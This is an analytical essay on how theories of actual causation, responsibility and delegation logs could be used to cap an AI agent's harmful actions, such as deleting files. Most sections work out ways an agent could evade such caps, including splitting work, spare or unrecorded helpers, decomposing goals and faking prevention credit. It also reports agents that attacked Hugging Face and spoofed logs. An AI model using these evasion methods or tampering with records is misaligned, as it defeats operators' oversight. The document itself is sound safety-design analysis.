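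Some philosophers would count every event in a chain as a cause of the outcome but treat the earlier events as weaker causes. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock consider a legal case in which a chain of four events leads to a final harm. All four are causes under the Halpern–Pearl definition, but the later ones need fewer unusual conditions to produce the harm and so count as stronger causes. Urbaniak and colleagues give an example that makes this view attractive. Someone drops a match far from a gas station, and it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the pumps. That person seems less responsible than someone who drops a match beside a pump.

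A limit that holds an agent less responsible for outcomes reached through unlikely links is safe only if the agent can't exploit this. An agent that starts a chain of ten obedient scripts gains nothing, because no step is unlikely. But if the operator judges what is unlikely and the agent knows its helpers better than the operator does, the agent could choose a route that it expects to work but that looks like a freak accident to the operator.

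### Antidotes and assassins

The definitions also give odd results about who prevented a harm. In a case known as bogus prevention, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard who doesn't know this adds an antidote, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would say the antidote did not cause the survival. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions it did, because it would have made a difference if the coffee had been poisoned. Under the 2015 definition the antidote is not a cause by itself, but the antidote and the absence of poison together are a cause.

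The 2015 definition fails on a variant in which the assassin, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good, poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added the antidote. The victim survives, and would also have survived if the bodyguard had done nothing. But if we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of his survival under all three versions of the definition. Halpern again relies on normality, because a world with poison and no antidote contradicts the story.

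These cases matter for a limit if the agent can earn credit for preventing harm and use it to offset its charges. Our agent could back up the files and start a helper that deletes the originals only if a backup exists. If we hold the deletion fixed, the backup is a cause of the data's survival, so the agent would earn credit for rescuing data that only its own helper threatened. The simplest protection is to give no credit for prevention.

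The table compares the results for single actions under three definitions. "Jointly" means that the action is only part of a cause.

| Action and outcome | But-for test | Halpern and Pearl, 2001 | Halpern, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starts its script while a standby is ready; files lost | No | Yes | Yes |
| One of two scripts that delete the same files at once; files lost | No | Yes | Jointly |
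| Antidote in coffee without poison; victim survives | No | Yes | Jointly |
| Antidote that provokes the poisoning; victim survives | No | Yes | Yes |

### Rival definitions

Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of actual causation is the right one, and thinks the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* cites several rival definitions by Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens. One of them, by Beckers alone, combines counterfactuals with the NESS test. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed that test, which counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. If two scripts delete the same files at once, each passes the test, because each was sufficient without the other.

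Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that a definition based on this test agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition under certain conditions, which all of Halpern and Pearl's examples satisfy. He also added normality to the theory because the equations alone did not match people's judgments.

The versions can disagree even about an ordinary case, such as two companies polluting a river. Company A dumps 100 kilograms, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies are causes under every version. If it takes 50, each company is a cause under the older versions, but the 2015 version counts only the two together as a cause. If it takes 80, the 2015 version counts only A. Under the older versions, B is also a cause if A could have dumped an amount too small to kill the fish alone but large enough to kill them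 when added to B's 60 kilograms. The law would typically treat B as a contributing cause, and Halpern doubts that B's status should depend on how much A could have dumped.

Hall responds to such conflicts by accepting two concepts of causation. According to Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, he distinguishes dependence, where the effect would not have happened without the cause, from production, where the cause helped to bring the effect about. Of the two, only production is transitive. Lewis, by contrast, insisted that causation as such is transitive, partly to deal with preemption.

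Hall's distinction fits the file example well. When the agent's script deletes the files before a standby can, the agent produces the loss, but the loss doesn't depend on it. If the agent instead switches off a safeguard that would have stopped somebody else's script, the loss depends on the agent, but the other script produces it. A limit based only on dependence misses the first case, and one based only on production misses the second. A cautious designer could penalize the agent if either applies, but this would also penalize it for everything that people do in response to it.

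### Degrees of responsibility

A yes-or-no definition treats a voter who helped a candidate win by 11 votes to 0 like one who helped her win by 6 to 5. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility separates them. If an action is not a cause of the outcome, its degree is 0. Otherwise it is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that we have to move away from their actual values before the outcome depends on the action. In the 6–5 vote, each winning vote already matters, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 vote, five other people have to switch sides before any one vote matters, so the degree is 1/6. If the vote is 1,001 to 0, it is 1/501. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people share out responsibility.

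The degrees don't add up to 1 as probabilities do. The six majority voters in the 6–5 election have a degree of 1 each, for a total of 6, and the degrees of the 11 unanimous voters total 11/6. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, one voter controls a block of 8 votes and another a block of 3, and both back the winner. The first has a degree of 1, and the second has 1/2 because his votes would decide the result if the first voter split his block 4–4.

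For our agent with a standby, the degree of responsibility depends on whether we accept as reasonable a world in which the standby stays idle. If we do, the loss depends on the agent's command without our changing any other variable from its actual value, so k = 0, the degree is 1 and the charge is 1,000. If we don't, we first have to make one change, which is to make the standby unready, so the degree is 1/2 and the charge is 500. Further standbys would reduce both again. Chockler and Halpern give the same two degrees for Suzy's throw.

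Splitting the work also matters when harm occurs only past a threshold. Suppose that a service fails once 500 files are missing, and the agent deletes 1,000 of them in 100 decisions of 10 files each. Any one decision would have made a difference only if 50 of the others had not been made, so its degree of responsibility for the failure is 1/51. A cap on the degree of responsibility for each decision could permit all 100, so the operator has to assess the agent's decisions together.

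All these degrees assume that we know what happened and how the world works, and an outcome has no cause in this sense until it has occurred. A limit that has to stop an agent in advance needs a forecast. Chockler and Halpern supply one under the name of degree of blame:

blame = sum over possible situations of (probability × degree of responsibility in that situation).

The probabilities are those the agent assigned before it acted. Suppose it saw a 50% chance that a standby was ready, and we use the stricter rule, which gives 1/2 when a standby is ready and 1 when none is. Its degree of blame is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, for a charge of 750.

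An agent's degree of blame can differ from its degree of responsibility, because blame depends on what the agent believes. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern also describe a doctor whose patient dies after the doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame for the death is 0 if judged by what the doctor believed, but high if judged by what the doctor should have known. An operator would have to judge an AI agent by what it should have known, or the agent could lower its blame by not finding out what its helpers do.

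### A poisoner who would have tried again

The formulas so far treat an action as a variable like any other, but agents choose their actions based on what has already happened, so an agent's fallback plan can change its score. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, examine this in a model where several agents act over many steps and each sees only part of the situation. An agent's information state is what it bases a choice on.

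In their first example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and poisons it each time unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons the water at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Saving the victim would require changing the first action and also keeping the assassin from poisoning the water at the second chance. Under the but-for definition, the cause of death is therefore a pair of actions, poisoning the water the first time and not poisoning it the second. Counting the second action as part of the cause is strange, because the assassin left the water alone only because it was already poisoned.

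Triantafyllou and colleagues generalize this into a requirement they call *counterfactual eligibility*. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the alternative world. Otherwise the action belongs to the contingency.

A second example shows a fault in Halpern's definition. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the poisoned wine fixed and move the antidote to the wine, the victim lives, so under this definition the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death. Yet the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, because the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote. Taking normality into account doesn't fix the problem, because a world where the assassin poisons the drink containing the antidote is less normal than what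 happened. We therefore have to exclude that world, and then nobody, including the assassin, caused the death.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use this example to motivate *actual cause-witness minimality*, the requirement that the cause and the contingency together be as small as possible. Halpern's third condition keeps the cause as small as possible but lets the contingency contain anything. Changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so a combination that also includes the bodyguard's action is too large.

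Their own definition includes both requirements. To apply it, we find a smallest set of actions that would have prevented the outcome if changed or fixed together. The actions in this set that the agents would have chosen with the same information are the cause, and the rest are the contingency. The cause is the first poisoning in the first example and the assassin's choice of the wine in the second.

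The definition still doesn't handle every case. Suppose the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added an antidote. The smallest set of changes that would have led to the victim's death is removing the antidote while keeping the poison. The bodyguard acts before the assassin and has the same information in the actual and counterfactual worlds, while the assassin doesn't. The antidote therefore still counts as a cause of the victim's survival, unless we again take normality into account, which the definition allows.

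### Correcting the score

To score an agent instead of a single action, Triantafyllou and colleagues start from a version of the Chockler–Halpern rule. An agent's degree is the highest value of

m / k

over all causes, where m is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause, and k is now the number of actions in the cause and the contingency together. When the agent deletes 1,000 files in 100 decisions and the service fails, any 51 of those decisions form a cause. All 51 are the agent's, so its degree is 51/51 = 1, and splitting the work gains it nothing.

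An assassin who would have tried again after failing has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, compared with 1 for an assassin who would have tried only once. The degree is 1/2 because the cause contains one action and the contingency another. This result depends on counting every action in the contingency. Chockler and Halpern's original formula counts only variables that we move away from their actual values. It would not count the second action, because the assassin did leave the water alone the second time.

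The correction is to leave an agent's own actions out of the contingency when counting. If w of them are the agent's, its score for that cause is

m / (k − w).

The persistent assassin's score becomes 1/(2 − 1) = 1, the same as for an assassin who would have tried once. Triantafyllou and colleagues then take a weighted average over all the causes and contingencies instead of the single highest value, so the score also reflects the number of ways an agent could have changed the outcome. The weights can be chosen in different ways, and they tried four schemes.

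This only partly solves the problem of an agent with a standby. If the standby is the agent's own later action, it no longer reduces the agent's score. But if the standby is a separate helper that counts as an agent itself, its action remains in the contingency and the first agent's score is still 1/2, even if the first agent set up the helper for that purpose.

### The Goofspiel experiment

Triantafyllou and colleagues measured how often the older definitions break the two requirements in Goofspiel, a card game of bidding for prizes. Two agents played as a team against two opponents. Each player held cards numbered 1 to N, and in each round the team with the higher total bid won a prize card worth its face value. The players followed simple fixed rules, though the opponents' play included some randomness. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the agents failed to win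 and looked for the actions that had caused the failure.

Even in a simple game, the outcome can have many causes. In one game with five cards each, every player matched every prize and the result was a 0–0 draw. The new definition gave 19 combinations of cause, alternative action and contingency. The first agent could have won the game for the team by opening with a 1 or a 2 instead of a 5. The second could have won it by opening with a 1, a 2 or a 3 if one later card had also been different. As the scoring included more of these combinations, most of the responsibility moved from the first agent to the second.

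When the two agents have six cards each, they take 12 actions in total. In at least half of these games, Halpern's definition wrongly included two or more actions in causes instead of contingencies, and the but-for definition wrongly included three or more. Most games had at least 13 causes under Halpern's definition, and in most of them at least four causes failed the minimality requirement.

Correcting these errors changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined total of up to 50 to 112 percent, depending on the scoring method, out of a possible 200 percent. These figures are the largest changes in any game, not typical ones. The Chockler–Halpern rule was the most sensitive to breaches of counterfactual eligibility, but breaches of minimality changed its scores in only one of the 250 games.

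The researchers searched exhaustively through combinations of up to four actions, with full knowledge of every player's rule and of the chance events in each game. Within those limits, the experiment shows that the choice of definition can change who gets most of the responsibility, even in a small game with undisputed facts. It doesn't show which definition is best for limiting an agent, because the two agents were partners who moved at the same time, and neither could start or instruct the other.

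Averaging lets an agent lower its score by adding helpers, a drawback that couldn't show up in the card game. Suppose our agent starts one helper, which deletes the files, and there is no standby. The agent's command and the helper's deletion are both causes. If the helper counts as an agent and the causes have equal weight, our agent scores 1 for its command and 0 for the deletion, an average of 1/2. With a chain of ten helpers, its score is 1/11. The older rule takes the highest value instead of the average, so the agent's score stays at 1 however many helpers it adds.

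## The view that recorded delegation should decide

On the fourth view, an agent is accountable for whatever its helpers do, and those helpers are identified from a delegation log instead of counterfactuals.

Organizations already work largely this way. A manager who approves a payment answers for it, even if a colleague would have approved the same payment an hour later. An auditor can establish who is responsible from the signature, without a theory of causation. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) observe in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a set of proposals from Google DeepMind, that delegation between people ties authority to responsibility. They argue that AI agents need an equivalent, because otherwise responsibility becomes so spread out that nobody can tell who is to blame.

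In the file example, the log records that the agent started the script and the script deleted 1,000 files, so the charge is 1,000. A standby that never ran doesn't change the charge, whoever owns it. If the operator keeps a running total, splitting the work doesn't help the agent either. So for helpers that appear in the log, the rule passes all three tests of decomposition resistance. It also avoids clinginess, since the employee who read an accurate report and deleted her own files wasn't working for the agent.

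Some causal knowledge is still necessary, because someone has to know which process deleted the files. A computer can log that as it happens, but not what a standby would have done.

### Liability firebreaks

Suppose a user gives a task to assistant A, which passes part of it to B, which passes part of that to C. In Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, liability follows the contracts. If C's mistake causes a loss, A holds B liable under their agreement, even if B blames C, and B seeks compensation from C. B also checks C's work and sends A a signed report, so A has to judge only how well B checks.

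In a long chain, nobody can reasonably expect the user to audit the last helper. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose liability firebreaks, which are points fixed in advance where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

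We can apply this to the 10-file limit by placing a firebreak wherever the agent starts a script. If the agent accepts liability, the script's deletions count against the agent's allowance of 10. A script with permission to delete 1,000 files might exceed that, so the agent has to go back to its operator. The script's permissions set the worst case, so nobody needs to predict what it will do. Tomašev and colleagues also say that an agent should pass on only part of its own permissions. For a numerical cap, this has to mean dividing the allowance, because if each subagent had a separate one, the total could exceed the cap.

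A firebreak closes the loophole only if it leaves the agents further up the chain liable. If B's acceptance of liability released A, A could start a helper whose only job was to accept liability. Tomašev and colleagues hold that agents answer for the whole of any task they take on, which suggests that A stays liable alongside B. They would also have B back its promise with a deposit of money that it can lose if its work fails.

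Asking for fresh authority has a different weakness. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without much thought, and that a person with no real control may end up in the delegation chain merely to absorb liability. If an approval removed the agent's charge, the agent would have a reason to ask often without explaining much.

The scheme also needs a rule for very simple helpers. Tomašev and colleagues normally reserve the word "delegation" for tasks more complex than a subroutine could handle, and they would let short, predictable, low-stakes tasks skip the protocol. A fixed deletion script could therefore fall outside the definition. The operator would have to count whatever such a simple helper does as the agent's own act, or the limit would again not cover the script.

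### Treating a group of agents as a firm

Contracts help little when many agents produce a result together and none is fully responsible. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider this problem in *Distributional AGI Safety* because they think general intelligence might first emerge from a network of more limited agents. They point out that company law places liability on the firm as a single legal entity, not on its individual employees. They think this precedent suggests the problem can be solved if someone builds similar legal and technical structures for groups of agents.

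One such structure is a register. Before entering a market with other agents, every agent would need an unforgeable identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. This would include agents that other agents help to create. If our agent started twenty subagents, all twenty would have the same registered owner, and an operator could give them a single shared allowance.

A firm also has a fixed list of employees and some assets, while a group of agents that forms by exchanging messages may have neither. If the firm is charged, an injured party knows whom to sue, but an operator still doesn't know which agent to stop. *Distributional AGI Safety* accepts that overseers would still need to identify all the agents responsible for a harmful behavior.

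### Splitting a fixed amount of accountability

Under the contract rule, several agents can each answer for the whole loss. If A, B and C each answer for the same 1,000 files, their charges total 3,000. This is harmless when the charges are used to enforce a limit, because each charge counts against a separate allowance.

Other rules divide a fixed total. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, gives each handover a delegation degree α between 0 and 1, the fraction of decision-making authority that passes to the helper. At 0 the helper only makes recommendations, and at 1 it acts without review. In a chain where a principal delegates to agent 1, agent 1 to agent 2, and so on up to agent k, the accountability weights are

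wⱼ = α₁ × α₂ × … × αⱼ × (1 − αⱼ₊₁) for every agent before the last,

wₖ = α₁ × α₂ × … × αₖ for the last.

Each agent receives the authority that reaches it, minus the part it passes on. For three handovers with a degree of 0.9,

w₁ = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
w₂ = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081
w₃ = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

These weights sum to 0.9, but Sun states as a lemma that the weights sum to one. In general, the intermediate terms cancel and the sum is α₁, the degree of the first handover. The missing 0.1 is the authority that the principal kept, and the definition assigns no weight to it. The lemma holds if we add a weight of 1 − α₁ for the principal.

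The repaired rule still rewards delegation. The table shows how it divides the loss of 1,000 files among the principal and its three helpers when every degree is 0.9, and again when the principal raises the first degree to 0.99.

| | Files charged, all degrees 0.9 | Files charged, first degree 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | 100 | 10 |
| Agent 1 | 90 | 99 |
| Agent 2 | 81 | 89 |
| Agent 3 | 729 | 802 |

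The principal reduces its charge to 10, which is within its allowance, by supervising its first helper less. At a degree of 1 it is charged nothing. Agent 1 can do the same by handing more authority to agent 2. Most of the charge falls on the last helper, which may be a script that no longer exists by the time anyone looks for it. The rule has one advantage over the averaging rule for actual causes, because the principal can't reduce its share by lengthening the chain below its first helper.

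Sun also proves an upper limit on any one agent's share, which is 1 − (1 − 0.9)³ = 0.999 in this example. An upper limit keeps one agent from taking all the blame, but a safeguard against delegation needs a lower limit on the share of the agent that started the chain. Sun has not yet reported any experiments. One planned test checks the upper limit on 10,000 random chains, but it would not reveal the error in the lemma, because the upper limit holds even when the principal's share is missing.

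### How much of a chain survives in the log

All these rules depend on what an auditor can reconstruct afterward. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical failure. Agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on that calls an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log shows B's call but not that the task came from A.

They propose two measures. For each relevant action i, let dᵢ be the number of parties in the true chain, from the program that carried out the action back to whoever first asked for it. Let rᵢ be the number that an auditor can recover, counting back from that program without gaps. Over n actions,

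attribution completeness = (number of actions with rᵢ = dᵢ) / n

attribution chain depth = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n.

Suppose a script makes ten deletions, and the chain behind each runs from the script through a subagent and our agent to the user. If the log records all four parties for six deletions and only the script for the other four, completeness is 0.6 and depth is (6 × 4 + 4 × 1)/10 = 2.8.

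A limit on our agent depends mainly on whether the recovered chain reaches that agent. A log that always preserves the script, the subagent and the agent, but never the user, has a completeness of zero, although it is good enough to count everything against the agent's limit. Both measures also weight all actions equally. If 99 harmless file reads have complete chains and one command that deletes 1,000 files has none, completeness is 99%. An operator would do better to measure the share of total harm that can be traced to the agent under the limit.

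Nian and colleagues' own evidence suggests that the lower end of the delegation chain is easier to record. They report on Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps signed records. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But its records covered only the immediate executor and the session, not the full delegation chain above them.

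When logs are missing, another of their methods can recover part of the chain. It hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, so that someone with the key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens (short pieces of text) correctly. It also recovers the order of the passages, but not which agents communicated with each other. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they developed all the tools themselves and have not yet fully audited any deployed system.

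### Helpers that leave no record

Even a perfect log of delegation covers only declared helpers. If our agent lies to an employee and she deletes 1,000 files as a result, the agent has delegated nothing, so its charge is zero. Under the intervening-act rule, a court would at least examine whether her choice was informed. The log gives the desired answer for three of the four cases we considered under the second view (the script, the other company's model and the accurate report), but not for the lie.

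A helper can also be built from parts that look harmless. Tomašev and colleagues warn that someone can divide an illicit goal into innocent-looking subtasks. Our agent might order a list of old files from one contractor and a program that deletes listed files from another, then leave both where somebody else's scheduled job will run the program on the list. The log would show two ordinary orders and no instruction to delete anything. Parts can also come from outside without the agent planning it. In a scan of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, Nian and colleagues found a community-written add-on that fetched code from an unverified source and ran it. An auditor can't use the add-on's records to trace what such code does.

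Other helpers never appear in the register. *Distributional AGI Safety* mentions that agents may be copied, deleted and restarted, or may create proxies. An operator can refuse to run any program without a registered owner, but only on machines the operator controls. The paper recommends keeping agents in a closed environment with monitored exits, but acknowledges that their economic value depends on reaching the outside world.

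These gaps are worse than ordinary bookkeeping gaps, because a rule that holds an agent responsible only for its recorded helpers gives the agent a reason to use unrecorded ones. One response is to hold the owner of an account or machine responsible for any unexplained effect that came from it. Owners would then have a reason to keep good records, but an agent that broke into someone else's account could shift responsibility to that account's owner.

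### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

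The contractor, Ryan Greenblatt, reports in a summary under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the board, each in a separate sandbox. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

OpenAI had meant the agents to stay isolated, so an official record of delegation would show OpenAI starting each agent and no agent delegating to another. Under a rule based on that record, OpenAI would answer for the whole attack, as it would if we treated the agents as a firm. That is a sensible result for compensating Hugging Face. But each agent would answer only for its own actions, so an agent that proposed a method or talked others into joining would incur no charge for what the others did. A firebreak would not have helped, because no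 agent had a declared helper and so none would have reached the firebreak.

Holding the 1,200 agents responsible as a single body would cover any organizers, but also the roughly 500 that stayed out of the attack. Sun's weights can't be calculated because they require a chain with a delegation degree for each handover, and a message board provides neither the chain nor the degrees.

An investigator could use the messages as a record if they are reliable. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs and that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Signed logs make later changes detectable, but they don't stop an agent from writing a false entry.

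Even reliable messages would not settle who is accountable for whom. For outcomes that several agents produce together, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a network that links two agents if one's output influenced the other's actions. A message log shows who wrote to whom, but an agent may already have been doing what a message proposed. To find out whether the message influenced the agent, an investigator has to ask what the agent would have done without it.

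## Outcomes that would have happened anyway, and blame divided among many helpers

If an agent would have joined the attack on Hugging Face even if it had not read a particular message, then the message did not change what the agent did. If we apply the same reasoning to each member of a group in turn, we can end up blaming none of them.

Arbital credits Stuart Armstrong with first noticing the simplest case. Two AIs receive the same task and normally share the work, but if either does nothing, the other does the whole job. Each AI therefore calculates that its own actions change almost nothing, even if together they change a great deal.

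Suppose agents A and B have to delete 1,000 files, and each deletes 500. Then

The outcome is 1,000 if A, B or both act, and 0 if neither acts. A's difference is 0 because the outcome would still be 1,000 if only B acted, and B's difference is 0 for the same reason. Their joint difference is 1,000 because the outcome would fall to 0 if neither acted.

All three calculations are correct. Each compares the actual world with a different alternative, so the individual differences need not add up to the joint one. They can also add up to more than the joint difference. If A unlocks the folder and B deletes the files, neither can do any damage without the other, so each makes a difference of 1,000 and the sum is 2,000. A sum that is too high makes a limit stricter than it needs to be, while a sum of zero lets the agents delete everything.

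An agent's operators can act as its backup. Armstrong and Levinstein measure an AI's impact by comparing the actual world with one in which the AI was never turned on. They concede in a footnote that people would probably try turning it on again. The comparison world would then soon contain the same AI doing the same work, so its measured impact would be close to zero. They think the AI could be built to ignore these later attempts, but they leave the details to other work.

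### A backup that the agent builds itself

In Arbital's two-round version, the agent builds the backup before the job begins. In round 1, our agent starts a second agent that will delete the files if they are still there. In round 2, our agent deletes the files itself.

Suppose the operator assigns blame for each round separately. Round 1 looks harmless because the agent was going to delete the files in round 2 with or without a backup. Round 2 also looks harmless because the backup would have deleted the files if the agent had done nothing, so the agent receives no blame for either round.

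Charging for the whole policy from the start fixes this, as it does for the standby that an agent starts itself, and the charge is 1,000. Krakovna's inaction rollouts would also give a charge of 1,000, in round 1, because the backup deletes the files if the agent stays idle after building it.

But the whole-policy charge works only if the backup would not have been there had the agent done nothing. It fails for Armstrong's original pair, since B exists and has its orders whatever A does. It also fails if the operator would have replaced an idle agent. If A had done nothing since Monday, the operator might have given the job to another agent on Tuesday, and the files would still be gone.

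The operator also has to decide what counts as the start. If the operator measures responsibility afresh for each task, a backup left over from last week's task is already part of this week's baseline, and the agent can delete the files without being blamed.

An earlier starting point, chosen so that the agent takes account of its backup, also has a drawback. According to Arbital, an agent that minimizes its impact across several tasks has a reason to interfere with the later ones. It might use round 1 to build something that steadies the weather, so that its actions in round 2 disturb the weather less. Or it might try to influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact.

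### Assuming that the other agent is off

Armstrong and Levinstein foresaw that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce. In the file example, A would calculate its charge as though B were off. With B off, the files would survive without A, so A's charge is 1,000. B's charge is also 1,000, by the same reasoning.

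Under the same assumption, agents that need each other can have a large impact together while each counts as low-impact, and Armstrong and Levinstein use this on purpose. Suppose a laser must be aimed at an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would refuse, because deflecting an asteroid has an enormous impact. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore divide the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice calculates one coordinate and considers only worlds where Bob is off. The laser misses in those worlds because the other coordinate is missing, so Alice can give the right answer and still have a low impact. Bob reasons the same way about Alice, and the laser hits the asteroid.

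A deletion job can be divided in the same way. If one helper unlocks the folder and another deletes the files, each helper's charge is zero when we assume the other is off.

With two agents, a designer could calculate the charge with the other agent on and with it off, and use the larger figure. With three, testing with the others all on and all off is not enough. Suppose any two of three helpers can together delete the files, and all three act. Removing one matters only if exactly one of the other two acts. The designer therefore has to try every combination of the other helpers, and for each of twenty subagents there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, combinations.

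An agent that builds things can also exploit the assumption. A follow-up post, *high impact from low impact continued*, describes an AI that creates a robot instead of sending its coordinate. The robot will output the right coordinate if the other AI is off and do something else if it is on. The penalty on the robot's maker applies only when the other AI is off, so the robot has to be harmless then but is unrestricted when the other AI is on, which is the situation the designers expect.

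Armstrong and Levinstein found a similar problem when they considered having an AI build its general idea of low impact into a subagent. The rule "Do nothing if the other AI is off, and start a nuclear war if it is on" counts as low impact as long as the other AI is off. It looks artificial, but they found no easy way to exclude such rules. They describe indifference as a patch for one particular problem, and warn that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe.

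### The three tests compared

The table below uses a version of the degree of responsibility from Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*. They study plans in which several agents have each agreed to do certain tasks, such as upgrading a highway before a holiday weekend. If the plan fails, an action that is part of a cause has degree

1 / k,

where k is the number of variables in the cause plus the number held fixed, for whichever cause containing the action makes this total smallest. If one task is left undone and that alone ruins the plan, its degree is 1. If the plan needed n tasks and nobody did any of them, the cause consists of all n omissions, and each has degree 1/n.

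The table applies Alechina and colleagues' rule to helpers and deleted files, which their paper doesn't discuss. "Jointly" again means as part of a cause.

| Case | Total difference from inaction | But-for cause? | Cause under Halpern's 2015 definition? | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starts one script | 1,000 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Agent starts one script, and another party's standby is ready | 0 | No | Yes | 1/2 |
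| Agent starts two scripts by separate commands, and both delete the files at once | 1,000 | Neither command alone | Jointly | 1/2 for each command |
| Agent's script and another party's script delete the files at once | 0 | No | Jointly | 1/2 |

All the tests give the same result for the simple chain. They differ when a second process could also have deleted the files. The total difference then depends on who owns that process, and the result under Halpern's definition depends on whether the process ran. The but-for test gives "no" in all these cases, unless the operator tests the agent's two commands together.

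The older measure in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* gives the agent a degree of responsibility of 1 in the standby case, if we accept a world where the standby stays idle. The measure from Alechina and colleagues also counts whatever we hold fixed, so on the same facts the degree falls to 1/2 and the agent is held responsible for 500 files instead of 1,000.

A standby also makes the calculation harder. Alechina and colleagues prove that a computer can identify causes quickly in their team plans, because none of the equations contains a "not". It can also find the degrees quickly if each step has only one combination of earlier steps that makes it possible. These faster methods don't cover a standby, because it runs if it is ready and the first script has *not* done the job.

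Halpern's 2015 definition resists one kind of manipulation. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under all versions of the definition, the two people who voted for B did not cause A's victory. But Halpern reports that if a candidate C joins the race and gets no votes, B's two voters become causes of A's victory under the older versions. Those versions allow us to imagine that eight of A's supporters had switched to C. A would then lead C by 9 to 8, and one of B's voters could produce a tie by switching to C. The 2015 definition doesn't allow us to imagine the eight switches, so B's voters still aren't causes after C joins. However, adding idle helpers can greatly change the degree of responsibility.

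### Spare helpers lower the score

Suppose our agent deletes the 1,000 files itself while n helpers stand ready, each of which would delete the files if it found them still there. The corrected score from Triantafyllou and colleagues is m / (k − w), where m is the number of the agent's actions in the cause, k is the number of all actions in the cause and contingency, and w is the number of the agent's actions in the contingency. They don't work through a case with spare helpers, so the figures that follow come from applying their formula to this one.

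To save the files, we have to undo the agent's deletion and also keep all n helpers idle. The deletion is the cause, so m = 1. The helpers were idle only because the files were already gone, so their inaction belongs to the contingency, and k = n + 1. If the helpers count as separate agents and their hiring lies outside the model, w = 0 and

degree = 1 / (n + 1).

With nine spare helpers, the agent's degree of responsibility is 0.1, and its charge falls from 1,000 files to 100. With 99, the degree is 0.01 and the charge is 10, exactly the agent's allowance. The remaining 990 files count against nobody, because the idle helpers are not part of the cause. The agent did all the deleting in each case, but could lower its charge just by keeping more idle helpers on standby.

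Triantafyllou and colleagues searched combinations of at most four actions. An auditor who copied that search could miss the deletion altogether, because with four spare helpers, the smallest combination that saves the files has five actions.

Now put the hiring inside the model, and suppose that the agent hired all nine helpers with a single command. There are two ways to save the files:

- We undo the deletion and the hiring. Both were the agent's own actions, so its score is 1.
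- We undo the deletion and hold nine helpers idle. Its score is 1/10, as before.

With equal weights, the average is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, so the charge is 550. More helpers would lower the charge, but never below 500.

The agent can do better by hiring the helpers one at a time. For each helper, we can then either undo the hiring or hold the helper idle, which gives 2⁹ = 512 smallest combinations. Suppose the agent remembers whom it has hired. Once we undo one hiring, the agent makes all its later choices with different information, so they move into the contingency, where the correction ignores them. A combination that holds i helpers idle then scores 1/(i + 1), and the average over all 512 is

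(2¹⁰ − 1) / (10 × 2⁹) ≈ 0.20.

| How the model treats the nine spare helpers | Agent's degree | Files charged |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring left out | 0.10 | 100 |
| Hired by nine separate commands | 0.20 | 200 |
| Hired by one command | 0.55 | 550 |
| Counted as parts of the agent | 1 | 1,000 |

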